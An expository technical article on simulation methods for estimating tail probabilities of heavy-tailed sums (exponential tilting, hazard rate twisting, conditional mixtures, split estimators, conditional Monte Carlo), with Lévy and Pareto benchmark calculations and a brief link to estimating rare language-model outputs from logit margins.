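# Heavy-tailed sums as test problems for rare-event estimation, and the tails of neural network outputs

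## Rare-event estimation and the two kinds of tail

Rare-event estimation uses simulation to estimate the probabilities of events too rare for plain sampling to observe with the available computation. It developed around practical problems such as estimating the chance that an insurer's claims exhaust its reserve, the fraction of data that a congested network loses, and the crash rate of an autonomous vehicle. Asmussen and Kroese, in *Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails*, put the probabilities of interest at around one in a hundred for insurance and as low as one in ten billion for telecommunications. A simple mathematical problem underlies many of these applications. Given n independent random variables X_1, …, X_n with the same distribution and sum S_n, the problem is to estimate the probability p = P(S_n > u) that the sum exceeds a high threshold u.

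Which method solves this problem depends mostly on how fast the tail probability P(X > x) falls as x grows. Exponential tilting, the standard method, works very well when the tail is light but cannot be used when it is heavy.

### Why plain sampling fails

Plain sampling, or crude Monte Carlo, draws N independent copies of the sum and reports the fraction that exceed u. That fraction has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). For a tiny p, what matters is the error as a share of p itself, so the field works with the relative error: the standard deviation of an estimator divided by the probability it estimates. For plain sampling,

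relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

At p = 10⁻⁸, a relative error of 10% requires Np = 100, or 10¹⁰ samples, and a relative error of 1% requires 10¹². With only a million samples, there is a 99% chance of no hits, in which case the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that an estimate of zero cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

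A better method replaces the hit-or-miss count with some other random quantity Z whose mean is still p, and averages N copies of it. If one copy has relative error r, the average has relative error r/√N, so 10% accuracy costs 100r² samples. Plain sampling has r ≈ 1/√p. For any other method the question is how r behaves as u rises and p shrinks, and the literature mostly uses two standards:

- **Bounded relative error:** r stays below a fixed constant however rare the event becomes, so Var(Z)/p² stays bounded as u → ∞. The number of samples that suffices at 10⁻⁸ then also suffices at 10⁻⁸⁰, up to that constant.
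- **Logarithmic efficiency:** r grows more slowly than any negative power of p, so Var(Z)/p^(2−ε) → 0 for every ε > 0. Equivalently, log E[Z²]/log p → 2.

Bounded relative error is a stronger condition than logarithmic efficiency. According to *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas* (2016), logarithmic efficiency became popular because estimators with bounded relative error are hard to find. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) lists an even stronger condition, vanishing relative error, under which r goes to zero. All three conditions describe limits, and Asmussen and Kroese warn that an estimator that behaves well in the limit may not do so at a particular u and n.

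### Importance sampling and exponential tilting

Importance sampling replaces X's own density f with a density g under which the event is common, and multiplies each hit by the likelihood ratio f(X)/g(X). The resulting estimate is unbiased because multiplying f/g by the sampling density g gives f, and the integral of f over the event is p. This holds for any g that is positive wherever f is positive on the event.

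The variance, however, depends on g. The ideal g is the distribution of X given that the event happened. Every sample then has weight p, so the variance is zero. We can't use this g directly, because computing the weights requires p. *Rare events simulation for heavy-tailed distributions* (Asmussen, Binswanger and Højgaard, 2000) explains that it is still a useful guide, since it suggests choosing a g close to the conditional distribution.

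Exponential tilting is the usual way to get close. It multiplies the density by an exponential and rescales:

f_θ(x) = exp(θx) f(x) / M(θ), where M(θ) = E[exp(θX)].

The function M is the moment generating function of X, and θ > 0 sets how hard the tilt pushes towards large values. If every term of the sum gets the same tilt, the likelihood ratio is M(θ)^n exp(−θS_n), and the estimator is

Z = M(θ)^n exp(−θS_n) when S_n > u, and 0 otherwise.

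The standard rule is to choose θ so that each tilted term has mean u/n, which means solving M′(θ)/M(θ) = u/n. The tilted sum then has mean u and, for Gaussian terms, crosses the threshold half the time.

For standard Gaussian terms, M(θ) = exp(θ²/2), the tilted density is Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, and the rule gives θ = u/n. With ten terms and u = 17.75, the sum has standard deviation √10 ≈ 3.16, so the threshold lies 5.61 standard deviations above the mean and p is about 10⁻⁸. Tilting raises the mean of each term from 0 to 1.775. Integrating gives E[Z²] = exp(t²) P(G > 2t), where t = u/√n and G is a standard Gaussian variable, so the relative error of a single sample is about 2.5. Reaching 10% accuracy therefore takes roughly 640 samples, compared with 10¹⁰ for plain sampling. At p = 10⁻¹⁶, tilting still needs fewer than 1,000 samples.

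Tilting also works for exponential terms, where P(X > x) = exp(−x). Here M(θ) = 1/(1 − θ), which is finite only for θ < 1. The tilted term is again exponential, with mean 1/(1 − θ), and the rule gives θ = 1 − n/u. As u grows, θ approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The method works because it caps the weights. Whenever S_n > u, the factor exp(−θS_n) is at most exp(−θu), so a hit's weight is at most M(θ)^n exp(−θu). With light tails, this cap is not far above p. In the Gaussian example, the cap is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about fourteen times p.

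Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017), in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums*, use the cap to prove logarithmic efficiency for terms whose density falls roughly like exp(−x^β) with β > 1. The cap implies E[Z²] ≤ M(θ)^n exp(−θu) p. The right tilt is θ = β(u/n)^(β−1), so θu = nβ(u/n)^β. On a logarithmic scale, M(θ)^n grows like exp(n(β − 1)(u/n)^β). The cap therefore behaves like exp(−n(u/n)^β), as does p, so E[Z²] is close to p² on that scale. They remark that rigorous results of this sort are scarce when the number of terms is fixed. The classical theorems let n grow with u.

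The algebra works because, when a light-tailed sum is far above its mean, typically all of its terms are a little larger than usual. Tilting also raises all the terms a little, so it approximates their conditional distribution given that the sum is large, which is the target distribution for importance sampling.

### Light and heavy tails

All of this requires M(θ) = E[exp(θX)] to be finite for some θ > 0. By the usual definitions, X is light-tailed if it meets this condition and heavy-tailed if M(θ) is infinite for every θ > 0. A heavy-tailed X has no tilted density at any positive θ, so tilting cannot be used.

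Two narrower classes matter for sums. A positive variable X is subexponential if P(S_n > u)/P(X > u) → n as u → ∞, for every n (checking n = 2 is enough). It is regularly varying if P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α for some α > 0, where L, for example a logarithm, changes so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) → 1 as x → ∞ for every t > 0. Regularly varying variables are subexponential, and subexponential variables are heavy-tailed. Neither converse holds, but the heavy-tailed distributions in common use are all subexponential.

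Some statistics texts use "subexponential" for variables whose tails fall at least as fast as an exponential, which makes them light-tailed. Here the word has only its more established, heavy-tailed meaning.

| Distribution | Tail P(X > x) | Class | Value exceeded with probability 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, β > 1 | exp(−x^β) | light-tailed | 4.3 (β = 2) |
| Exponential | exp(−λx) | light-tailed, at the border | 18.4 (λ = 1) |
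| Lognormal | P(G > (log x − μ)/σ), G standard Gaussian | subexponential | 274 (μ = 0, σ = 1) |
| Weibull, 0 < β < 1 | exp(−x^β) | subexponential | 339 (β = 1/2) |
| Pareto | (1 + x)^(−α) | regularly varying | 9,999 (α = 2) |

A variable that is heavy-tailed in this sense can still have finite variance. A lognormal variable has finite moments of every order, and only its exponential moments are infinite. The Pareto variable with α = 2 has infinite variance.

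### Two ways for a sum to become large

For any distribution, the largest of n independent terms exceeds a high u with probability close to n P(X > u). A subexponential sum exceeds u with that same probability:

P(S_n > u) ∼ n P(X > u),

where ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. A sum of positive terms exceeds u whenever its largest term does. So, given that the sum has crossed u, the chance that a single term crossed u unaided is the ratio of the two probabilities, and it tends to 1. This is the single big jump principle: one term is huge and the rest take ordinary values. The terms need not share a distribution. In *The principle of a single big jump*, Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary state a version in which each term's tail is a constant multiple of one common subexponential tail.

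Weibull tails, with P(X > x) = exp(−x^β), can show either behaviour, depending on β. If a single term supplies all of u, the exponent in its tail probability is u^β. If each of the n terms supplies u/n, their exponents add up to n(u/n)^β. For β > 1, sharing u equally is more likely. With two terms, β = 2 and u = 6, one large term gives exp(−36) and two equal ones give exp(−18). For β < 1, a single large term is more likely. With two terms, β = 1/2 and u = 100, one large term gives exp(−10) and two equal ones give exp(−14.1). At β = 1, the exponential case, the exponents are equal, and the terms of a large sum share it in random proportions.

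In numerical checks of the principle, *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) compares sums of independent power-law variables with their maximum and with the theoretical tail, and finds reliable agreement even close to the peak of the distribution. However, Asmussen and colleagues, in the 2000 paper, describe approximations for heavy-tailed problems as mostly imprecise, and argue that even quite simple problems may therefore need simulation. Some simulation methods suit the heavy-tailed case, notably conditional Monte Carlo, which samples some of the variables and computes the probability over the remaining one exactly.

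*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that one of two terms can dominate a large sum even outside the heavy-tailed class, so a single dominant term does not prove that a tail is heavy.

### What a known answer can show

An estimator's error bar is usually computed from the same samples as the estimate. If those samples miss one of the ways the event can happen, both the estimate and the error bar are wrong.

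The probability that the sum of the same ten Gaussian terms lies beyond 17.75 in either direction is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose we estimate it with the same upward tilt and 640 samples. The estimator is still unbiased, because a tilted sum can fall below −17.75 and would then carry an enormous weight, but the chance of that is about 10⁻²⁹ per sample. In practice, every run returns something near 1 × 10⁻⁸ with an apparent relative error of about 10%, and repeating the run only adds false confidence. Comparing the estimate with the true value shows that half the probability is missing.

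How much a missed region matters depends on how probable it is. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that for many light-tailed problems it is enough to tilt towards the most probable region and ignore much less probable ones. The ignored regions inflate the variance, but a run of realistic size almost never reaches them and loses little accuracy as a result. They also caution that the approach risks underestimation. In the Gaussian example the two regions are equally probable, so the argument does not justify ignoring either one.

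Knowing the true probability also lets us tell which estimator is wrong when two disagree, and detect any error they share. For sums of independent variables, an exact formula or numerical integration often gives the tail probability to many digits. For a neural network, the reference value has to come from brute-force sampling. Wu and Hilton drew 2³² samples, about 4.3 billion, to check methods that had a budget of 2¹⁶. An output of probability 10⁻⁹ would appear about four times in that many samples, so the reference value itself would have a relative error near 50%.

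### Activations, logits and margins

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. An activation is a vector of internal values computed for a given input. In the models that Wu and Hilton studied, multiplying the final activation by a fixed matrix produces all the logits. The margin of a target token is its logit minus the largest other logit. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token outputs the target exactly when the margin is positive, so a rare output is a tail event for the margin.

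Each logit is thus a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation, so the question about sums applies here too. When a rare token has the largest logit, have many coordinates shifted a little, or has one become very large? The coordinates depend on one another, so the theorems for independent terms do not apply directly. The formal definitions do not help much either, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, which makes its logits bounded and, strictly speaking, light-tailed. It remains an empirical question whether logits and activations behave like light-tailed or heavy-tailed variables at probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

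Published methods make different assumptions about the tail. The simplest baseline of Wu and Hilton treats the margin as Gaussian. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue that activations have a heavy-tailed structure dominated by outliers, and they fit a heavier-tailed distribution. The assumption can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 5.61 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁸. For a two-sided exponential variable, which is still light-tailed, the probability is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

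## Lévy sums: an exact tail on which exponential tilting fails

The Lévy distribution has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, yet a one-line formula gives the exact tail probability of a sum of independent Lévy variables. It is a good first test for rare-event methods because exponential tilting cannot be applied to it, and the formula gives an exact value for checking any replacement. The distribution is one of the stable laws, whose sums have the same shape as a single term apart from shift and scale. Its tail is regularly varying with index α = 1/2.

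### The exact tail

A Lévy variable with scale c has the same distribution as c/G², where G is standard Gaussian. It exceeds x exactly when |G| < √(c/x), so

P(X > x) = P(|G| < √(c/x)) = erf(√(c/(2x))),

where the error function erf(z) is the probability that |G| < z√2. For large x this is close to √(2c/(πx)), a power law with exponent 1/2.

The formula for sums follows from a second description of the same variable. A standard Brownian motion started at zero first reaches height √c after a random time, and that time is Lévy with scale c. Once there, the motion starts afresh, so climbing n such steps takes the sum of n independent Lévy times. The same climb is a single passage to height n√c, which takes a Lévy time with scale n²c. Therefore

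P(S_n > u) = erf(n√(c/(2u))).

For n = 10, c = 1 and u = 10¹², the probability that the sum exceeds u is 7.98 × 10⁻⁶, even though half of all single draws are below 2.2. Plain sampling needs about 12.5 million samples to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

The single big jump approximation n P(X > u) and the exact value both round to 7.978845608 × 10⁻⁶. This agreement is closer than the principle guarantees, because two errors of about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ each cancel almost entirely. The approximation counts outcomes with two terms above u twice, and it omits outcomes in which the sum exceeds u but no single term does. These errors nearly cancel because the expansion of erf has no even powers, so the Lévy tail has no term in 1/u.

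### Why no tilted density exists

The Lévy density is f(x) = √(c/(2π)) x^(−3/2) exp(−c/(2x)) for x > 0. For any θ > 0 the product exp(θx) x^(−3/2) falls until x is about 3/(2θ) and then grows without limit, so M(θ) = ∫ exp(θx) f(x) dx is infinite however small θ is. As with any heavy-tailed variable, that leaves no tilted density to sample from. (A negative θ causes no trouble, and tilting does work for the chance that a lognormal sum is unusually small.)

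The problem may not be apparent when a program estimates M(θ) by averaging exp(θX) over a finite sample. The estimate can look ordinary, but it drifts upwards as the sample grows.

One way to make the integral finite is to cut the density off at a cap, so that the tilted density is proportional to exp(θx) f(x) up to u and zero beyond. Now M(θ) is finite for every θ. But a tilt of this kind never produces a term above u, and such terms are how the event nearly always happens. We can compute what remains:

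P(S_n > u, no term above u) = erf(n√(c/(2u))) − 1 + (1 − P(X > u))^n ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹.

That is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ of the true probability, so capped tilting converges to an answer about 280,000 times too small. Drawing more samples does not correct this error.

Exponential tilting still fails if the cap is raised. The tail probability falls as the inverse square root, so the cap must be 10,000u to lose only 1% of the probability, yet half of all terms that exceed u lie below 4u. A tilt strong enough to favour values near u, such as θ = 1/u, multiplies the density at the cap by e^10000, so practically every draw lands near the cap. Weakening the tilt enough to avoid this leaves values near u about as rare as under plain sampling.

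### Forcing one term to jump

If one huge term causes the event, an obvious fix is to generate that term deliberately. We pick one of the ten terms at random, draw it from the distribution of X given X > u, and draw the other nine as usual. Each sample has weight n P(X > u)/K, where n = 10 and K is the number of terms above u. K is almost always 1, so the weights hardly vary.

This proposal violates the basic condition for importance sampling because it gives zero density to every outcome in which the sum exceeds u but no single term does. Reweighting cannot recover outcomes that are never sampled. In the 2000 paper, Asmussen and colleagues give this proposal as their first counterexample to copying the limiting behaviour of heavy-tailed sums.

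The size of this bias depends on the distribution. The forced jump misses exactly the outcomes that capped tilting keeps, so in the Lévy example the bias is under four parts in a million, which a practitioner could accept. For ten Pareto terms with tail (1 + x)^(−2) and u = 1,000, where the probability is again about 10⁻⁵, the forced jump misses nearly 2% of the probability. The nine ordinary terms add about 9 to the sum on average, so a term slightly below 1,000 is often enough to bring the sum above u.

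Their second counterexample concerns a single Weibull variable with P(X > x) = exp(−x^β) and β < 1. Given that X exceeds a high threshold x, the excess X − x, divided by x^(1−β)/β, has a distribution close to a standard exponential. Drawing the excess from that exponential and reweighting gives an unbiased estimator with infinite variance, because the true excess has a heavier tail than any exponential and the ratio of its density to the proposal density grows without bound. At β = 1 the same method has zero variance. An approximation can thus converge to the right conditional distribution and still be useless as a proposal, since convergence in distribution does not bound the density ratio in the tail.

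Samplers based on limit theorems can also fail for random walks. Asmussen and colleagues estimate the probability that a walk with negative drift ever exceeds x. Their sampler draws a time T from the approximate distribution that the limit theorems give for the time of the big jump, then forces the walk to cross x at T. One version allows an earlier crossing and the other forbids it. For steps of lognormal or Weibull type, both versions have infinite second moments at every x. For Pareto steps with α > 1, the version that forbids earlier crossings also has an infinite second moment, and for α > 2 the version that allows them is not logarithmically efficient.

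They did find a proposal that works for sums with a fixed number of terms. It draws every term from a density h with a far heavier tail than f, falling only slightly faster than 1/x. This is logarithmically efficient for lognormal, heavy-tailed Weibull and regularly varying terms, which include Lévy terms. The second moment contains the factor κ^n, with κ = ∫ f²/h > 1, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of terms n. Changing only one term's distribution to h does not work, because some other term may become large by itself, and the weight then need not be small.

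### The inefficiency theorem

All of these proposals for sums are state-independent, meaning that they draw the terms independently, regardless of the size of the running sum. Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi (2005), in *Importance Sampling Simulation in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, proved that such sampling has a hard limit for certain events. Later papers often cite this result more broadly than it was stated.

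Their event concerns a random walk whose steps have negative mean. The walk starts at zero, and the question is whether it rises above u before it first falls below zero. The right tail of a step is subexponential and behaves like x^(−α) on a logarithmic scale, with α > 1. The left tail behaves like x^(−β), with β > 1, or is lighter than any power, in which case β = ∞. The sampler may use any new step distribution, including one that depends on u, but must draw all steps independently from it. Writing m for the smaller of α and β, they show that every such sampler satisfies

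lim sup log E[Z²]/(−α log u) ≤ 2 − m/(α(1 + m)) as u → ∞.

Since the probability p of the event behaves like u^(−α) on this scale, logarithmic efficiency would require the value 2, and no state-independent sampler reaches it. When β is at least α, the bound is 2 − 1/(1 + α). For α = 2, this means that E[Z²] is at least about p^(5/3), so the required number of samples grows at least like p^(−1/3). That could still be a great improvement on plain sampling, which needs a number that grows like p^(−1). At p = 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants, the two rates give a thousand samples and a billion. The loss is worse for heavier tails. The same bound has also been proved for the event that a single-server queue with heavy-tailed service times grows past u customers before it empties.

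The proof compares two ways the event can occur. In one, the first step jumps over u. To keep the weights small in this case, the new distribution must put substantial mass above u, which leaves less mass below u. In the other, the walk makes about u^(1−γ) moderate steps of size about u^γ, for a suitable γ between 0 and 1, and then one big jump. Each moderate step is now less likely than under the original distribution, so it multiplies the weight by a factor above 1. The number of these factors grows with u, and their product makes the second moment too large.

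A sum of ten terms has only ten factors, so this mechanism is absent. The theorem therefore does not rule out state-independent sampling for P(S_n > u) with n fixed, and the heavy-tailed proposal of Asmussen and colleagues shows that such sampling can be logarithmically efficient. The theorem also does not apply to Lévy steps, because it requires α > 1 and they have no finite mean.

### Hazard rate twisting

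Juneja and Shahabuddin found a close relative of tilting that always exists. They tilt by the hazard function Λ(x) = −log P(X > x), which measures how rare a value is, instead of by x itself. Ben Rached, Benkhelifa and colleagues (2014), in *A Fast Simulation Method for the Sum of Subexponential Distributions*, write the new density as

g(x) = (1 − θ) f(x) exp(θΛ(x)), with 0 < θ < 1.

For any continuous distribution, Λ(X) is a standard exponential variable, so the normalising constant is finite whatever the tail of X. The tail of g is the original tail raised to the power 1 − θ. For Lévy terms, this lowers the tail index from 1/2 to (1 − θ)/2.

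For identically distributed subexponential terms, Juneja and Shahabuddin take θ = 1 − n/Λ(u) and prove logarithmic efficiency under mild conditions on the hazard rate. They also prove that this result holds with any positive constant in place of n. Ben Rached and colleagues extend the method to terms with different distributions. They choose the θ that minimises the largest weight any outcome in the event can have.

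The Lévy benchmark shows how little the guarantee may say about a particular case. When one large term causes the event, integrating the squared weight gives approximately

E[Z²]/p² ≈ P(X > u)^(−(1−θ)) / (n(1 − θ²)^n).

Here Λ(u) = 14.04, so the standard rule gives θ = 0.29 and a single-sample relative error of about 72, compared with 354 for plain sampling. The best possible θ, about 0.52, reduces the error to 44. Replacing n with the constant 1 in the rule keeps the same asymptotic guarantee but gives θ = 0.93 and a relative error of about 10,700, thirty times that of plain sampling. The large error comes from the factor (1 − θ²)^(−n), which arises because the method distorts all ten terms although only one has to be large. This factor becomes negligible on a logarithmic scale as u grows, but it dominates at a probability of about 10⁻⁵ with ten terms.

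Juneja, Shahabuddin and Chandra (1999) address this in *Simulating Heavy Tailed Processes Using Delayed Hazard Rate Twisting* with a delayed version that leaves the ordinary part of the distribution nearly unchanged and twists only beyond a chosen level. They developed it for the maximum of a random walk with negative drift.

### Drawing each term with the running sum in view

The ideal sampler, with zero variance, is itself state-dependent. Suppose the sum so far is s and k terms remain. Given that the final sum will exceed u, the next term has density

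f(x) P(S_(k−1) > u − s − x)/P(S_k > u − s).

If s has passed u, both probabilities are 1 and the next term has its original distribution. If one term remains and s is small, that term must make up the whole difference u − s. The erf formula gives every probability in this expression for Lévy terms, but for other distributions these probabilities are generally unknown, so practical methods approximate them.

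Dupuis, Leder and Wang did this with a mixture algorithm, which Hult and Svensson (2009) describe in *On importance sampling with mixtures for random walks with heavy tails*. At each step before the last, if the current sum s has not yet passed u, the sampler draws the next term from f with some probability, and otherwise from f conditional on exceeding a(u − s), where a is a fixed number slightly below 1. If the sum still has not passed u at the last step, the sampler draws the last term from f conditional on exceeding u − s.

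The fraction a fixes the problem with the forced jump. If every term were at most a times the gap remaining before it, the sum of the first i terms would be at most (1 − (1 − a)^i)u, which is less than u. So whenever the sum exceeds u, the jump part of the mixture could have produced at least one of the terms. Hult and Svensson use this to show that the weight never exceeds a constant times P(X > u), which implies bounded relative error. Their theorem allows any index α > 0, so it covers Lévy sums.

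If the coin is set so that each of the n = 10 terms is equally likely to be the large one, the limit of E[Z²]/p² is at most ((n − 1)a^(−α) + 1)/n, which is 1.049 for a = 0.9 and α = 1/2. A single sample then has a relative error of about 0.22, and five samples are enough to reduce it to 10%.

Some distributions are awkward to sample conditionally on a large value. For the jump part, Hult and Svensson offer to substitute either a Pareto draw or a draw from f scaled by a large constant times u. *Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling* (2009) compares this scaling mixture with the Dupuis–Leder–Wang sampler on ten terms with tail (1 + x)^(−3). The target is the mean of the sum given that it exceeds a high quantile, and each estimate uses 10,000 samples. At exceedance probability 10⁻⁵ the true value is 154.74. Over 100 runs, the scaling mixture averages 154.39 with a standard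 deviation of 1.3, and the Dupuis–Leder–Wang sampler averages 153.83 with a standard deviation of 2.7. Plain sampling has a standard deviation of 492.

At exceedance probability 10⁻², however, the scaling mixture's estimates average 20.04, with a standard deviation of only 0.17, while the true value is 19.26. The Dupuis–Leder–Wang sampler's estimates average 19.257, but their standard deviation is more than twice as large, so ranking the two by standard deviation alone would favor the less accurate scaling mixture.

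Other state-dependent samplers handle long walks. Blanchet and Liu use a similar mixture and obtain bounded relative error when the number of terms grows with the threshold. *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2008) gave the first sampler with bounded relative error for the all-time maximum of a walk with general heavy-tailed steps.

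Bassamboo and colleagues tested their state-dependent sampler on queue overflow, where they could also calculate the true probability. They ran 18 combinations of tail index, load and threshold with 500,000 samples each. With a threshold of 1,000, a tail index of 2 and moderate load, the 95% interval was 2.25 × 10⁻⁷ ± 0.015%. The true value lay outside the interval in three of the 18 cases, compared with about one expected. All three had the lower threshold of 100 and light power-law tails, with index 9 or 19, where the asymptotic formula behind the sampler is least accurate. They then used an adaptive algorithm that starts from the same formula and learns the overflow probabilities from simulation. This improved the accuracy about tenfold on similarly difficult cases.

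In *State-dependent Importance Sampling for Estimating Expectations of Functionals of Sums*, Ben Amar, Ben Rached and colleagues (2022) compute the proposal numerically instead of deriving it from a limit theorem. They use hazard rate twisting but let the twisting parameter θ depend on the step and the running sum. Working backwards from the last term, they choose the θ at each possible sum that minimises the estimator's second moment over the remaining terms. The method requires only that the terms be independent. They tested it on small values of lognormal sums and on ratios of lognormal variables, so its performance on a large Lévy sum is still unknown.

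*Achieving Efficiency in Black Box Simulation of Distribution Tails* (2021) states that earlier methods for sums of heavy-tailed variables apply only when the variables are mutually independent. It develops samplers for more general functions of random inputs.

### Two ways to keep the tilt

Ordinary tilting also works if the exponent is capped. Rajhaa and Juneja do this in *State-independent Importance Sampling for Estimating Large Deviation Probabilities in Heavy-tailed Random Walks*, leaving the variable itself unbounded. Their density is proportional to exp(θ min(x, u)) f(x), with θ = −log(n P(X > u))/u. Below u this is an ordinary tilt. Above u the density is f times a constant, so the integral is finite and terms can be arbitrarily large. Each term exceeds u with probability close to 1/n, so a typical sample contains about one large term.

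They prove bounded relative error for α > 2, both for fixed n and for n growing with the threshold. The Lévy index is far below that range, but direct calculation shows that the method still works on the benchmark. The normalising integral is 1.105, its tenth power is 2.71, and E[Z²] is about 2.71p². The relative error of a single sample is therefore 1.3, compared with 2.5 for exponential tilting on ten Gaussian terms at 10⁻⁸.

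Murthy, Juneja and Blanchet (2012), in *State-independent Importance Sampling for Random Walks with Regularly Varying Increments*, combine the two failed proposals. Capped tilting only produces outcomes with no term above u, and the forced jump only produces outcomes with at least one. So they split the event:

P(S_n > u) = P(S_n > u, some term above u) + P(S_n > u, no term above u).

Separate simulations estimate the two probabilities, the first with a forced jump and the second with capped tilting, and the sum of the two estimates is unbiased. Their theorem shows that, for centred terms with α > 1, the relative error vanishes as n grows, provided u is above a suitable power of n.

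A rough estimate of the small second probability is enough. With θ = −log(n P(X > u))/u, no weight in the Lévy example exceeds 8.4 × 10⁻⁶. The simulation's error may be very large relative to the 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ it estimates, but it is at most 0.2% of p per sample. The forced jump contributes another 0.13%.

Splitting also avoids the inefficiency theorem, because Bassamboo and colleagues ruled out a single step distribution for the whole event, and splitting uses several. For the event that a walk exceeds u before falling below zero, Murthy and colleagues use state-independent sampling for each part and obtain bounded relative error when α > 2.

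The table collects the calculated values for the Lévy sum with n = 10, c = 1 and u = 10¹².

| Method | Relative error of one sample | Samples for 10% | Tail index α covered by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 354 | 12.5 million | any |
| Hazard rate twisting, standard θ | 72 | 520,000 | any α > 0 |
| Tilt with capped exponent | 1.3 | 170 | α > 2 |
| Conditional mixture, a = 0.9 | 0.22 | 5 | any α > 0 |
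| Split event | below 0.003 | 1 | α > 1 |

The last row makes the split look better than it is. In a short run, every forced-jump weight will almost certainly equal n P(X > u) and every capped-tilt sample will probably be zero, so the program returns n P(X > u) with an estimated error of zero. For Lévy sums that happens to be correct to ten digits. Lowering the threshold does not make the test much harder, because the relative gap between n P(X > u) and the true value is only about 0.26p², or 0.003% even at p = 1%. The Lévy benchmark therefore detects methods that miss the big jump, but it doesn't test whether a method handles the ordinary terms correctly. Testing that requires a distribution whose ordinary terms noticeably change the answer, such as the Pareto with α = 2. Asmussen and Kroese handle such sums by conditional Monte Carlo, without changing the distribution.

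## Random sums of Pareto variables: conditional Monte Carlo

For Pareto terms, conditional Monte Carlo gives a one-line estimator with bounded relative error, which Asmussen and Kroese published in 2006. They tested it on a sum with a random number of terms, because such sums describe both the waiting time in a queue and the ruin of an insurer.

### Queues, ruin and geometric sums

Customers arrive at a single server at random times, at rate λ, and each needs an independent service time U. The server keeps up only if the traffic intensity ρ = λE[U] is below 1. In the long run, a customer's waiting time W then has the same distribution as the highest point of a random walk that starts at zero and whose steps are a service time minus the gap between two arrivals. From the start, and again from each new record, the walk goes on to set a higher record with probability ρ. The amounts by which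 records rise are independent, with density P(U > y)/E[U]. Adding them up gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

W = X_1 + … + X_N, with P(N = n) = (1 − ρ)ρ^n for n = 0, 1, 2, …

The same sum gives the probability that an insurer with reserve u is ever ruined, if claims arrive at random and premiums come in steadily. If premiums exceed expected claims by a fraction θ, then ρ = 1/(1 + θ).

Integrating the service-time tail makes the terms heavier by one power. Write F̄(x) = P(X > x) for the tail of a term. Service times with tail (1 + x)^(−(α+1)) produce terms with F̄(x) = (1 + x)^(−α). A service index of 1.5, which means a finite mean and an infinite variance, therefore gives terms with α = 0.5, whose mean is infinite. The single big jump approximation becomes

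P(W > u) ≈ E[N] F̄(u) = ρ F̄(u)/(1 − ρ).

### Reference values

Pareto sums have no formula as short as the erf formula for Lévy sums, but an ordinary integral gives their tails to many digits. Take α = 3/2. The Laplace transform E[exp(−sX)] is singular only along the negative real axis, and bending the inversion integral around that axis gives

P(S_n > u) = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ exp(−ut) Im[(a(t) + i b(t))^n] dt/t,

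where Im denotes the imaginary part, b(t) = 2√π t^(3/2) exp(−t), and a(t) = (3/2) exp(−t) Σ t^k/(k!(3/2 − k)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, … For n = 1 the imaginary part is b(t) and the integral equals (1 + u)^(−3/2), as it should.

When u is large, only small t matter, so expanding the integrand in powers of t produces a series in u. For four terms it begins

P(S_4 > u) = 4u^(−3/2) + 30u^(−5/2) − 82.5u^(−7/2) − …

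At u = 1,000 these three terms sum to 1.27437 × 10⁻⁴, and the next term changes that total by less than one part in a million. The single big jump approximation 4F̄(1,000) is 1.26302 × 10⁻⁴, about 0.9% too low. Unlike the Lévy benchmark, this benchmark therefore tests how an estimator treats the ordinary terms of the random sum.

When the number of terms is geometric, (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ(a + ib)) replaces the n-th power in the integral. With ρ = 0.5 and u = 2,153.4, where the single big jump approximation is exactly 10⁻⁵, the result is 1.00279 × 10⁻⁵. Asmussen and Kroese simulated 10 million sums and obtained 1.0027 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95% interval of ±0.044%. A very long run of a good estimator can therefore also serve as a reference, accurate to between three and four digits.

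Asmussen and Binswanger (1997), in *Simulation of Ruin Probabilities for Subexponential Claims*, took their reference values from two other sources. For one family of power-law claims, built as mixtures of exponentials so that the transform is explicit, they used exact ruin probabilities that Abate, Choudhury and Whitt had computed by numerical transform inversion. For Pareto claims few exact values were available, and they used Panjer's recursion. It rounds each term to a grid and then computes the distribution of the random sum one grid point at a time. If f_j is the probability that a rounded term equals j grid steps and g_k the probability that the sum equals k steps, then for a geometric N

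g_k = ρ(f_1 g_(k−1) + … + f_k g_0)/(1 − ρf_0), starting from g_0 = (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρf_0).

Rounding every term up and then every term down gives upper and lower bounds on the true tail, and a finer grid can make these bounds as tight as needed. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of grid points, which rules the method out for very heavy tails, where the threshold can be enormous. With α = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and a probability of 10⁻¹¹, it is about 10²².

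### Holding back the last term

The obvious way to apply conditional Monte Carlo is to sample all terms but the last and compute the probability that the last one pushes the sum above u. The estimator is F̄(u − S_(n−1)), or 1 if the sum of the sampled terms already exceeds u. Conditioning never increases variance, because it replaces the last term's randomness with an exact average.

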